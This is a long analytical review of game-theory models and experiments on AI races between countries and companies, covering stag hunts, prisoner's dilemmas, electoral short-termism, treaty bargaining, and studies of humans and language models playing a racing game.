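Abraham and colleagues assume that the harm a race does to all sides doesn't depend on how much the winner gains. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the two are connected. If superintelligence would let one country dominate the others, its rivals have a reason to attack before that country finishes building it. The prospect of dominance therefore makes racing both attractive and dangerous. As Roussel and colleagues summarise the argument, a race makes both war between great powers and loss of control so likely that the game is a stag hunt.

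In the RAND example, with *x* at 0.3, racing alone raises a country's expected prize by a fifth of the gap between *A* and *B*. If the expected harm to each country from war and loss of control grew with the prize and always exceeded a fifth of that gap, even an enormous prize would not produce a prisoner's dilemma.

The threat of war may be weaker than this suggests. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over an apparently harmless research project. Leaders may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But Rendall et al. think a state might risk an attack if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

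Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt by revising its payoffs in three steps. They intend the numbers only to rank the outcomes.

| | Races alone | Neither races | Both race | Paces alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view of those who favour racing | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting catastrophic risks | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that the winner would dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
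| After counting the gains from cooperation and deterrence | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

The first revision makes the race more harmful but leaves it a prisoner's dilemma. The second gives racing alone and mutual restraint the same payoff, and the third breaks the tie in favour of restraint. A sceptic could object that the third revision assumes that the countries can cooperate, which is the point in dispute, but the argument works without that revision. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum subtract the catastrophic risks only when both countries race, although a lone racer could also lose control of its AI. If they subtracted one point for that risk, racing alone would be worth 2 after the second revision, and the game would already be a stag hunt.

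Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that AI would give one country dominance, because that would require a large lead. A country whose AI was slightly better than its rival's might gain little military advantage, since it would still have to manufacture weapons in large numbers. Rivals could also steal the leading model, train their own models on its outputs or sabotage the data centres that run it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that an AI that rapidly improved itself might open up a much larger lead, but argue that such rapid progress would also make it more likely that nobody controlled the result.

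Players may race to develop a technology even when they think it is not worth having. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. When total resources stay the same, adding firms leads to more speed, less safety and a greater chance of catastrophe. If there are enough firms, they race even though developing AGI has a negative expected value.

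Suppose safe AGI is worth 8 to the firm that builds it and a catastrophe is worth −10 to every firm. If the chance of catastrophe is 50 percent, the builder's expected payoff is −1. If a rival builds AGI instead, the firm's expected payoff is −5, so it would rather build AGI itself, though it would prefer that nobody built it. The expected payoff from building AGI is negative when the chance of catastrophe is above 8/(8 + 10), or about 44 percent, which is the doom threshold for these payoffs.

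*Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, from the University of Chicago, says that a firm can sometimes escape this trap by credibly committing to caution, because its competitors should then slow down too. In a prisoner's dilemma, a rival would not slow down in response. Firms in this model can adjust their speed by degrees, and they have less reason to hurry when a competitor slows. If countries behave similarly, a leader could gain something from moderate restraint even without a treaty.

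### The case for racing

People who think the risk is small have the simplest reason to race. In the RAND model, each country is worse off by exactly *c* when both race than when both pace. If *c* is 1, each country loses 1 in a mutual race, but a country that paced while its rival raced would lose another 16. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma, though each country loses little when both race. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that both sides may even prefer a race to a pause if the probability of doom is very low and the gain from winning is larger than the loss from losing.

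Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out two further arguments of this kind before rejecting the case for racing. The first is that AGI might cure diseases and speed up economic growth, and delay would postpone these benefits. The second is that delay might improve safety little, because researchers may need powerful AI systems to learn how to control them, or to do some of the safety research. They reply that if a race doubles the pace of development, researchers have only half as long to work with each generation of AI before the next one replaces it. This reply is strong if safety research takes time whatever tools are available, but weaker if a new generation can quickly solve problems that the last one could not.

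Others would race because they fear domination. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essays on AI reportedly influenced policymakers in Washington, wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake" in the race to AGI. People who share this fear expect that an authoritarian winner would abolish free elections and spread its system of control permanently. Even if they think AI is dangerous, they may regard defeat as nearly as bad as a catastrophe, and so demand a great deal of assurance before they agree to pause.

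That assurance may be hard to get. Aschenbrenner called the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful", according to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) argues that traditional arms control is poorly suited to AGI. Rendall and colleagues point out that inspectors can count planes and missiles more easily than they can measure what an AI system can do. Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain.

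Weak verification can justify racing even in a stag hunt. In the RAND example with *c* at 20, suppose a government cannot inspect its rival and thinks the rival is as likely to race as to pace. Its expected payoff is 42 from pacing and 48 from racing, so it should race, even though it prefers a mutual pause to any other outcome. Showing that the AI race is a stag hunt is therefore not enough to show that a country should pause.

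Better inspection could change that government's choice, but only if it is affordable. In Gan's model, a mutual pause can hold only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from the pause. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the later a country cheats, the faster it could catch up with the frozen frontier and the less time its rival would have to respond. In his example, the countries can sustain the pause until about month 19. If monitoring cost half as much, the pause could last until about month 32. If it cost twice as much, they could not sustain the pause at all.

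All these arguments for racing depend on what the rival is likely to do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no rival is certain to race, and that a country that starts racing may lead its rival to race too. They take no position on whether a country should race if its rival is certain to.

Some researchers doubt that China is racing. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, argued that it did not yet appear bent on reaching superintelligence first. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that the contest with China is not a race and not worth running. But Roussel and colleagues report that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a plan to pursue superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion in investment. A company's plan does not establish what the Chinese government wants. Even if China is holding back now, it might respond to an American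 pause by racing, as the laggard does in Subversion.

### Changing the assumptions

The RAND model uses the same *c* whether one country races or two. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a second racer might add to the danger. Suppose a lone racer lowers each country's payoff by 10 and two racers lower it by 30. A country still prefers to race against a pacing rival, because 66 is more than 60. But if the rival is already racing, the country expects 34 from pacing and 30 from racing, so it paces. This is a game of chicken, in which each side wants to do the opposite of the other. Each country then has a reason to commit to racing first, so that the other holds back.

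The number of winners matters too. If the runner-up can finish its own AGI soon after the winner, being first is worth less and racing becomes less tempting. But the world would then contain a second powerful system, built by a country that may have cut corners to catch up. A country might even do better by coming second and learning from the leader's mistakes. If *A* were 80 and *B* were 100, racing would leave a country at least 4 worse off whatever its rival did, and both would pace without any agreement.

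The two governments may also disagree about the risks, and one confident government is enough to start a race, however worried the other is. Suppose one puts *c* at 20, the other puts it at 10, and each knows what the other believes. The less worried government will race whatever the other does. The more worried one then expects 40 from racing and 24 from pacing, so it races too.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are becoming more worried. They cite expert warnings, opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety and the declaration that 28 countries signed that year at Britain's Bletchley Park summit. The trend is less steady than they suggest. As Arbel and Tokson note, President Trump rescinded Biden's order as one of his first acts in office, and six months later the White House published an AI plan titled "Winning the Race".

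The two-country models also treat each country as a single player. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. The race between companies could continue even if both governments wanted to slow down.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much companies might accelerate one another. He models the period between AI that automates the engineering of AI systems and AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. In one scenario, three racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4 percent. If one company adopts the slower pace alone,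 the others slow down only partly. These figures are illustrative, not forecasts, but they suggest that a government that promises a rival that it will slow AI development would have to bind all its leading companies.

Roussel and colleagues point out that an American administration is also playing a domestic game, in which it tries to win the next election. Its best move in that game may conflict with the country's long-term interest.

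## How short horizons at home affect cooperation abroad

A government that leaves the burden of a safeguard to its successor is in much the same position as a state that leaves restraint to its rival. All of them would prefer that everyone shared the burden, but each does better by leaving it to others. In *A Perfect Moral Storm*, Gardiner (2006) compared the two problems in climate change and concluded that the problem between generations is harder to solve.

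### Successors and rivals

The usual account treats pollution by rival countries as a prisoner's dilemma. Gardiner instead imagines generations that never overlap. Each generation would still rather pollute, whatever the others do, and almost every generation would prefer that all showed restraint. The exception is the first, which would bear the burden of its own restraint without inheriting any benefit from it. If the first generation pollutes, the next has no reason to hold back either, and the same is true of each generation after that.

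Rival states can retaliate, link the dispute to trade or security, or agree on penalties for cheating. A later generation has none of these options against an earlier one, because the earlier generation is gone by the time the damage appears.

Successive governments are less isolated from each other than the generations Gardiner describes, because a new government can expose the failures of a predecessor that hopes to return to office. But any punishment may come years later, and nobody can recover the lost time.

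Gardiner also points out that the usual account of climate change as a prisoner's dilemma assumes that each country represents its future citizens as well as its present ones. If governments favour people alive now, they may negotiate a treaty that solves the present generation's problem and leaves later generations with most of the damage. Two governments might similarly agree on AI rules that prevent accidents during their own terms but allow systems whose dangers would emerge later.

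Fixing only short-termism or only the lack of cooperation may not be enough. The climate simulations in *Greenhouse gases mitigation. Global externalities and policymakers short termism* (2023) predict warming of about 5.6°C by 2100 if governments do not coordinate. Coordination lowers that by about 2.4°C, but emissions remain unsustainable. Warming is also severe if policymakers look further ahead but do not cooperate.

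### How impatience can break an agreement

Short horizons can also make the rivalry itself worse. Suppose two states play many rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, and each paces until the other races, then races for ever. A state with discount factor *δ* that keeps pacing gets the reward *R* in every round, which is worth *R*/(1 − *δ*) today. A state that breaks the agreement gets the temptation *T* once and the punishment *P* in every later round, which is worth *T* + *δP*/(1 − *δ*). Pacing is at least as good if

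*δ* ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*).

With a temptation of 5, a reward of 3 and a punishment of 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. McGillivray and Smith (2000) work through the same derivation for nations in *Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-specific Punishments*. They note that permanent retaliation is the harshest threat available, so if it cannot sustain cooperation between two nations, no milder threat can.

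Suppose that each round lasts one term of office. A leader has a discount factor of 0.95, but counts only what happens while in office and has an even chance of winning each election. The leader's effective discount factor is therefore 0.95 × 0.5, or 0.475. Pacing is then worth 5.7 to the leader and racing 5.9, so the agreement fails. Citizens with the same discount factor who expect to live with the results of every round would value pacing at 60 and racing at 24.

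The leader falls only just short of the threshold, and a 53 percent chance of re-election would be enough to save the agreement. Several assumptions matter more than the exact odds:

- **The length of a round:** If the states choose every year and elections come every four years, the agreement survives even in the last year of a term. A leader who races then gains 2 at once but loses an expected 5.9 over the years he or she might still govern. A round is roughly the time a rival needs to notice a breach and respond, so fast inspection can make up for short terms.
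- **Concern for what happens after leaving office:** If successors would keep the agreement, a leader who gives later outcomes even 1 percent of full weight will keep it too. But if a technical breakthrough raised the temptation to 10 for one round, the leader would need to give them about 14 percent.
- **The effect on votes:** If keeping the agreement raised the chance of re-election to 60 percent and breaking it lowered the chance to 40 percent, the leader would keep it. If voters rewarded racing by the same margin, the leader would have an even stronger reason to race.

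Elections alone are therefore unlikely to ruin an agreement that both countries value highly. They are more dangerous when cheating is very tempting and hard to detect, or when voters approve of it. An AI agreement could face all of these problems at once.

### Patience when the danger grows

Every round of the repeated game is the same, but AI may become more dangerous as a race goes on. Fudenberg and Koh's model of September 2026 allows for this. Each of two firms chooses a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment, and its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which might represent the state of safety research, rises at a fixed speed below 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. When it is above, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk can increase the further above it is.

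Until a disaster happens, a firm's own capability raises its profits at rate *α* and its rival's capability lowers them at a smaller rate *β*. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing as an "effective hazard", the constant risk that would make a race from the threshold worth as much as it is under the actual, changing risk. If *g* is the speed of safety progress, they find three cases:

- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
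- Between that value and (1 − *g*)*α*, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

When the hazard is low, a firm can do better by racing than by pacing permanently, whatever its rival does. When the hazard is high, a firm gains by slowing down for a while, even if its rival keeps racing, because a period of safety is worth more than the ground it loses.

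Patience matters because a race brings higher profits early and the greatest risk later. A higher discount rate means less patience, because future payoffs lose value faster. One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples sets *α* at 2, *β* at 1 and *g* at one-half, which puts the boundaries at 0.5 and 1. The risk rises steadily with the distance above the threshold. Their example uses a discount rate of 3, and the other two rows below apply their formulas to different rates. These rates are in the model's units of time and are not annual interest rates.

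| Discount rate | Effective hazard | What can happen in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.12 | Pacing |
| 3 | 0.90 | Pacing or racing |
| 7 | 0.47 | Racing |

The technology and its dangers are the same in every row. But if the risk jumped to a fixed level above the threshold, patience would not affect which case applied, because a racing firm would face the full risk immediately.

If firms can hide new models until they deploy them, they can sustain pacing at intermediate levels of risk only if the delay before others find out about the models is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies, such as the research organisation METR, could shorten this delay.

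The players in this model are profit-maximising firms, so applying it to states is tentative. A government that counts only what happens while it is in office would in effect add the risk of losing power to its discount rate, which would push it towards racing. Other differences between governments and firms would favour restraint. The firms consider only the profits they would lose in a disaster, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also counted the harm to society.

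### When patience helps less

In a stag hunt, a leader who trusts the rival to pace its development of a technology has reason to do the same, even if the leader does not care about later rounds. Patience cannot create that trust, because a longer term in office does not help a leader see what the rival is doing.

A short horizon can still turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the temptation payoff would be 5 without the risk of disaster, and the risk lowers it by 3, to 2, which is less than the reward of 3 for pacing together. A leader who thinks the disaster would probably come under a successor might count only half of that loss. The temptation payoff would then look like 3.5, which is more than the reward. This happens only if the gains from racing arrive sooner than the harm, because a short-sighted leader would discount both if they were equally far in the future.

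A longer horizon also makes a permanent lead more valuable. Suppose a state that breaks an agreement has a 25 percent chance of gaining such a lead, with a payoff of 5 in every later round, and otherwise faces retaliation as before. The discount factor needed for cooperation then rises from 0.5 to 0.67. If the chance of a permanent lead is 50 percent or more, no amount of patience is enough to sustain cooperation.

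Racing can also be a policy investment. Suppose racing lowers a government's payoff by 2 now and raises it by 1 in every later round. A leader with an effective discount factor of 0.475 values the later gains at 0.9 and will not start the race, while a leader with a factor of 0.95 values them at 19 and will. Short-sighted politicians may neglect an expensive national AI programme for the same reason that they neglect safeguards.

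### Agreeing on terms

Analyses of the repeated game also assume that the two sides have already chosen a deal. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) argues that states almost always have to bargain over the terms before they can enforce them, and that patience makes enforcement easier but can make bargaining harder.

In Fearon's model, two states prefer either of two deals to no deal, but they disagree about which is better. Each holds out in the hope that the other will give in, and both lose from the delay. The more they care about the future, the more they gain by holding out for better terms, which may bind them for decades, and the less a year's delay matters. In one of his examples, leaders who discount the future by 10 percent a year take a year on average to agree in the slowest equilibrium. At 5 percent, the average delay is two years by his formula.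 He acknowledges that the delay might disappear if states could make a continuous range of offers.

Fearon uses the model to reinterpret the early Cold War. In June 1955, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely. He thought this gave the United States bargaining power that it should not give up for little in return. Fearon reads this as a decision to endure a costly arms race in the hope of better terms later. He accepts that monitoring problems also discouraged serious talks in the 1950s, but thinks bargaining was the larger obstacle.

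An AI agreement would raise similar disputes. The United States might insist on keeping its lead in computing power, while China might prefer to wait until it narrowed the gap. Fearon lists elections among the things that make leaders discount the future, so a leader near the end of a term might settle sooner. Deadlines at home have helped before. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, negotiators made the key concessions in May 1967, just before the American side's authority from Congress expired.

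Leaders also need approval at home. In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described diplomacy as a two-level game, in which a leader bargains at the same time with a foreign government and with legislators and interest groups at home. He called the deals that would win domestic approval a country's "win-set". Two countries can reach a lasting agreement only if their win-sets overlap.

Suppose a treaty would divide the most advanced AI computing power between the United States and China. China would accept any share of at least 30 percent, and the US Senate would approve any treaty that left the United States with at least 60 percent. The countries could then agree on any American share from 60 to 70 percent. If senators worried about re-election demanded 75 percent, no deal would be possible, however patient the two leaders were. But a demanding legislature can also strengthen its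 negotiators' position. If the Senate insisted on 68 percent, American negotiators could truthfully say that they could not accept less.

*Re-election and Renegotiation* (2018) models a deal made before an election that becomes the starting point for any later renegotiation. In this model, the prospect of a new government can make an agreement more likely or cause talks to fail, depending on what the parties and voters want. For example, a foreign government might settle early if it fears the next government will be tougher, or wait if it expects a friendlier one.

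### Rivalry abroad or conflict at home

Domestic opposition might explain inaction even without a dilemma between states. Aklin and Mildenberger (2020), in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, make this case for climate policy, using statistics, archives and interviews with political elites. They argue that if free-riding were the main obstacle, governments would match one another's efforts and do little without a formal treaty. They find weak evidence for the free-riding account and attribute the politics of climate change to conflict within countries over who gains and who loses. Sprinz (2026), in *The Enduring Credibility Challenge of Long-Term Global Environmental Policy*, describes a wider shift among researchers away from treating long-term climate policy as a problem of international cooperation.

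Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, dispute what Aklin and Mildenberger take free-riding models to imply. Countries can free-ride even when they act without a treaty and do not copy each other. Suppose each unit of effort by one country brings a benefit of 10 to itself and 10 to another country, and each further unit costs more than the last. Each country stops when another unit would cost it more than 10, although the two together would gain 20 from that unit. Both do too little because they ignore the benefit abroad.

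Aklin and Mildenberger's argument probably applies to some AI safeguards better than others. Tests that stop a faulty system from harming hospital patients would mostly protect the country that required them, whatever its rival did, so pressure from companies would explain the lack of such tests better than rivalry would. A long pause in the most advanced research is different because a country that stopped developing AI alone might give a rival a military advantage, which a country that cuts its carbon emissions alone does not usually do.

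The two explanations can reinforce each other. Companies that oppose a safeguard for commercial reasons have a more persuasive case if they can point to a foreign competitor. Relations with China could therefore affect these companies' influence at home, even if China is not why they object.

### Whether democracies keep their promises

Scholars disagree about whether elections make a country a better or worse treaty partner. One worry is that a new government will abandon what the last one signed. The United States entered the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2015 under President Obama and left it in 2018 under President Trump.

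The prospect of withdrawal can also shorten the other side's horizon. Suppose a foreign autocrat has a discount factor of 0.95 and expects to rule indefinitely. If each American election brings a 50 percent chance that the United States will withdraw, the autocrat's effective discount factor is 0.475, the same as that of the elected leader in the earlier example. The agreement can fail even though the autocrat is patient and secure.

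McGillivray and Smith argue that elections make promises more credible. In their model, foreign governments refuse to cooperate with a leader who has cheated but resume cooperation once that leader has gone. Voters then have a reason to remove the leader, even if they wanted the cheating in the first place. McGillivray and Smith say that Gulf states treated Jordan this way, cutting economic ties because King Hussein would not enforce sanctions on Iraq and offering help soon after he died in 1999, though his son's policies were much the same.

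Leaders in this model care about their country after leaving office but also value holding office. If holding office is worth *V* per round, the discount factor needed for cooperation is (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *R* + *V*). With a temptation (*T*) of 5, a reward (*R*) of 3 and an office worth 10 (*V*), the required factor is about 0.17 instead of 0.5. Even quite impatient leaders would therefore keep their promises, provided that voters could replace them easily. McGillivray and Smith cite statistical work by Ashley Leeds that supports the idea of democracies cooperating more with one another.

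In *Electoral Incentives, Term Limits, and the Sustainability of Peace*, Conconi, Sahuguet and Zanardi (2017) model voters as more likely to re-elect leaders who keep the peace, which makes leaders who can run again less willing to attack. They report that in data on 177 countries since 1816, pairs of democracies fought less than other pairs, except when a term limit prevented at least one of the leaders from running again, as it does for an American president in a second term.

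However, term limits can also help cooperation. *Policymakers' Horizon and the Sustainability of International Cooperation* (Conconi and Sahuguet, 2009) finds that if voters judge mainly by recent events, leaders may collude to get each other re-elected in ways that weaken cooperation between their countries.

These arguments offer limited reassurance about an agreement between the United States and China. In both McGillivray and Smith's model and that of Conconi and colleagues, elections make cooperation easier only if both leaders are accountable to voters. If one is not, the pair's threshold for cooperation returns to 0.5. Voters also have to know about a breach before they can punish it, and a secret AI project is much easier to hide than a war. An election also could not reverse the outcome of a race that had already produced superintelligence.

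Short horizons might even encourage governments to sign treaties. A government may want its successors to act responsibly but prefer not to make the sacrifices itself, and a treaty can bind them. Harstad and Kessler, in *Present Bias in Politics and Self-Committing Treaties*, find that this motive can increase the number of countries that join an environmental agreement. The effect is strongest where politics is unstable and polarized and where each country's policy has limited effects on others. American politics is polarized, but a disaster caused by advanced AI could easily spread across borders, so the effect might be weaker for AI.

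A government that signs for this reason will prefer a treaty whose main burdens begin after it leaves office. Its rival would then not learn whether the country would keep its promise until the next government took over.

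## What controlled experiments show

Most of the models so far assume that players pursue their own payoffs and calculate well. In experiments, however, many people give up money to help strangers they will never meet, and many react to an opponent's last move instead of working out their best strategy. Experiments can therefore help show whether restraint fails because people do not care about the future or because they do not trust one another.

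### A race between two companies

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired strangers online and asked them to run rival technology companies. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The company that went further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies shared the prize.

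A winner, but not a loser, could also suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback equaled a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. With a maximum of 60 percent, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting data. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected appetite for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, to predict how people played. The results supported neither prediction. After the first round, people chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time at both risk levels.

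The researchers later added a group with a maximum risk of 10 percent, which chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. The difference from the group with a 60 percent maximum is statistically significant in a direct comparison, but the two groups played months apart and had different mixes of nationalities. South Africans made up 69 percent of the low-risk group and 23 percent of the other. Once the analysis controls for nationality and other characteristics, the level of risk has no significant effect.

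Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for patterns they had not predicted, using data from 338 participants. The clearest pattern was that players tended to match their opponents. When players had just chosen Safe, their odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if their opponent had just chosen Unsafe. A different statistical model, which allows some pairs to be more cautious than others, gives a ratio of only 1.3, just short of the usual standard of significance. Some of the apparent matching may therefore come from differences between pairs.

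The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who trailed was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this effect is barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). When a player had just chosen Unsafe, trailing slightly reduced the estimated chance that they would choose it again.

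These estimates are hard to interpret because Unsafe choices also put players in the lead. The leaders therefore include many people who would choose Unsafe in any position, which could hide a real effect of falling behind. Researchers could avoid this problem by randomly giving one player in each pair a head start. For now, the experiment offers only tentative support for the idea that a trailing country will race while the leader pauses.

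### Which game the players faced

A single round gives higher payoffs when both players choose Unsafe than when both choose Safe, so game theorists would call it Deadlock rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Both players choose the "bad" action, and neither has reason to regret it. Any dilemma must come from the prize and the setback at the end.

An average race lasts nine rounds. Two players who always choose Safe each earn 9 from the rounds and 50 from the shared prize, for a total of 59. Two who always choose Unsafe would each earn 68 without setbacks. If the maximum risk is *r*, they each expect 68 × (1 − *r*), which is less than 59 when *r* is above about 13 percent. A player who always chooses Unsafe against an opponent who always chooses Safe expects 121.6 × (1 − *r*), and the opponent gets 5.4.

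The table applies these formulas to the three levels of risk in the experiment and to a level of 30 percent, which nobody played.

| Maximum risk | Unsafe against Safe | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Safe against Unsafe | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock |
| 30% | 85.1 | 59 | 47.6 | 5.4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Stag hunt |
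| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Stag hunt |

If players had to stick to one choice throughout, the race would be a prisoner's dilemma only for maximum risks between about 13 and 51 percent. None of the three groups faced a maximum risk in that range.

However, players could change their choice from round to round, which restores the temptation to choose Unsafe. Suppose the maximum risk is 90 percent, the race lasts nine rounds, and one player chooses Unsafe only in the first round against an opponent who always chooses Safe. That player finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize with only a 10 percent chance of a setback. The player's expected payoff is about 99, and the opponent gets 8.6. If both players do this, they tie and expect 54 each, less than the 59 they would get by always choosing Safe. A choice between these two strategies is therefore a prisoner's dilemma even though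 the maximum risk is very high.

The rules can also reward a player for losing. With the same maximum risk, a player who chooses Safe once and then copies an Unsafe opponent finishes half a step behind but keeps 16.6 points and runs no risk. Two players who always choose Unsafe expect only 6.8 points each.

Coming second in a race to build dangerous AI would offer no such protection, because a disaster caused by the winner could harm everyone. In the RAND model, the size of that shared harm determines whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. The experiment cannot test how people respond to shared harm, because the game puts only the winner's earnings at risk.

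### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, play the same game against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, the models that chose Unsafe least often were OpenAI's GPT-5-nano (17 percent of the time), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 (22 percent) and Claude Opus 5 (33 percent). Three Google models chose it between 73 and 83 percent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano, at 54 percent, came closest to the human figure of 56 percent.

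People and models played differently despite their similar averages. Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven patterns and found all of them among the human players, while every race by Claude Opus 5 fitted one of two. When the instructions described a company's executive as a risk-taker instead of as very cautious, the models' Unsafe choices rose by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, a measured appetite for risk made almost no difference.

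Pham and colleagues also checked whether a model understood the game. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time. But it correctly worked out the current state of the race only 37 percent of the time and expected payoffs 17 percent. More capable models may do much better, but a sensible-looking move is weak evidence that a model has understood the race.

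The human results also differ sharply from a theoretical benchmark that Fernández Domingos and Han built, in which strategies that earn more spread through a population. Pham and colleagues report that its main version predicts Unsafe play rates of 99 percent at the lowest risk level, 98 percent at the middle level and 2 percent at the highest. The human rates at the same levels were 64, 56 and 56 percent. The benchmark comes close to the human rates only if successful strategies spread slowly and players often switch strategy at random.

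Language models might affect a real race by advising the people making the decisions. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 invented scenarios. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons while a rival faces the same choice. On average, the models chose the action best for the two sides together in 47 percent of prisoner's dilemmas and 57 percent of stag hunts.

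These averages hide large differences between models. Claude 4.5 Opus cooperated in 98 percent of prisoner's dilemmas, while xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast cooperated in 2 percent. GPT-5.2 cooperated in 59 percent of prisoner's dilemmas but only 31 percent of stag hunts, even though cooperation is easier to justify in a stag hunt. Newer models have since replaced many of those tested, but the results suggest that two governments could receive opposite advice about the same race because they consulted different systems.

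### Leaving something for the next group

*Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) used a game in which, unlike in the race game, careless players harm later generations. American online workers played in groups of five, called generations. Each group received a pool of 100 units, and each member could take up to 20. If the group took 50 or less in total, the pool refilled for the next group. If it took more, every later group got nothing. After each generation there was an 80 percent chance of another.

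Later groups could not repay or punish earlier ones, so a selfish player would take all 20 units. But 68 percent of players took no more than their fair share of 10 units. Even so, only four of the 18 pools that were to pass to a second generation survived the first, and none reached a fourth generation intact.

The reason is mostly arithmetic. Suppose that cooperative players take 10 units each and the others take 20. One greedy player is enough to empty the pool, so the pool survives only if all five players cooperate. If each player has a 68 percent chance of cooperating, the chance that all five do is 15 percent.

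Hauser and colleagues then let each group vote. Each of the five members proposed an amount, and everyone received the median proposal, so three cooperative players could overrule two greedy ones. All 20 pools survived in every generation. With the original 68 percent of players cooperating, a group would have a cooperative majority about 81 percent of the time. Voting also raised the share of cooperative players to 88 percent, probably because people no longer had to fear that others would waste their sacrifice. That raises the chance of a cooperative majority to about 99 percent.

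The vote had to bind everyone to work reliably. In another version, it bound only three of the five players, and the other two could take as much as they wanted. Hauser and colleagues simulated what would happen over 15 generations if people kept behaving as they had in the experiment. About 84 percent of pools survived with full voting and 1.5 percent with partial voting. They compare the partial vote to the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty that bound only some countries. An AI law that binds companies in one country but not their foreign competitors has the same weakness.

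FORRT's *Cooperating with the future*, an entry in a public record of replications, reports that Camerer and colleagues successfully repeated the experiment in 2018. The finding that people will vote to protect their successors is therefore fairly solid, at least for this game.

This result counts against the idea that voting by itself makes people short-sighted. But the voters in the game decided the policy directly and knew exactly what it would achieve. They did not have to elect a politician whose motives they could not see, or trust a later government to keep a promise. In several of the models of electoral short-termism, the problem comes from such hidden motives or unreliable promises.

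### Selfishness or distrust

Hauser's players had to care about the next group and also rely on the other members of their own. Bayle, Pinçon and colleagues (2026), in *Intragenerational conflict undermines cooperation with the future*, separated these two problems. A generation could take up to 60 units and had to leave at least 30 for the pool to refill. In some games one person decided for the whole generation, and in others three people could each take up to 20 units.

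Of the 137 people who decided alone, 97.8 percent left enough for the second generation. Among the 123 who shared the decision, only 69.9 percent kept to their fair share. At that rate, all three members of a group would do so about 34 percent of the time. Bayle and colleagues calculate that if people chose independently, the resource would last an average of 4.7 out of five generations with one decision-maker and 1.7 with three. It would last somewhat longer in practice, because some people took much less than their share and made up for others who took too much.

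Bayle and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which a player's restraint depends on concern for successors and, unless the player decides alone, on confidence in the other players. A group member who has to stay at 10 units to save the pool will do so only if concern multiplied by confidence is at least 0.25. Someone whose concern is 0.4 therefore needs confidence of at least 0.63.

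Bayle and colleagues also consider a less flattering explanation for the same results. Some players may have cared little about successors and told themselves that the others would save the pool anyway. The remedy depends on which explanation is right, because evidence that others are holding back would encourage a pessimist but might give a free-rider another excuse to take more.

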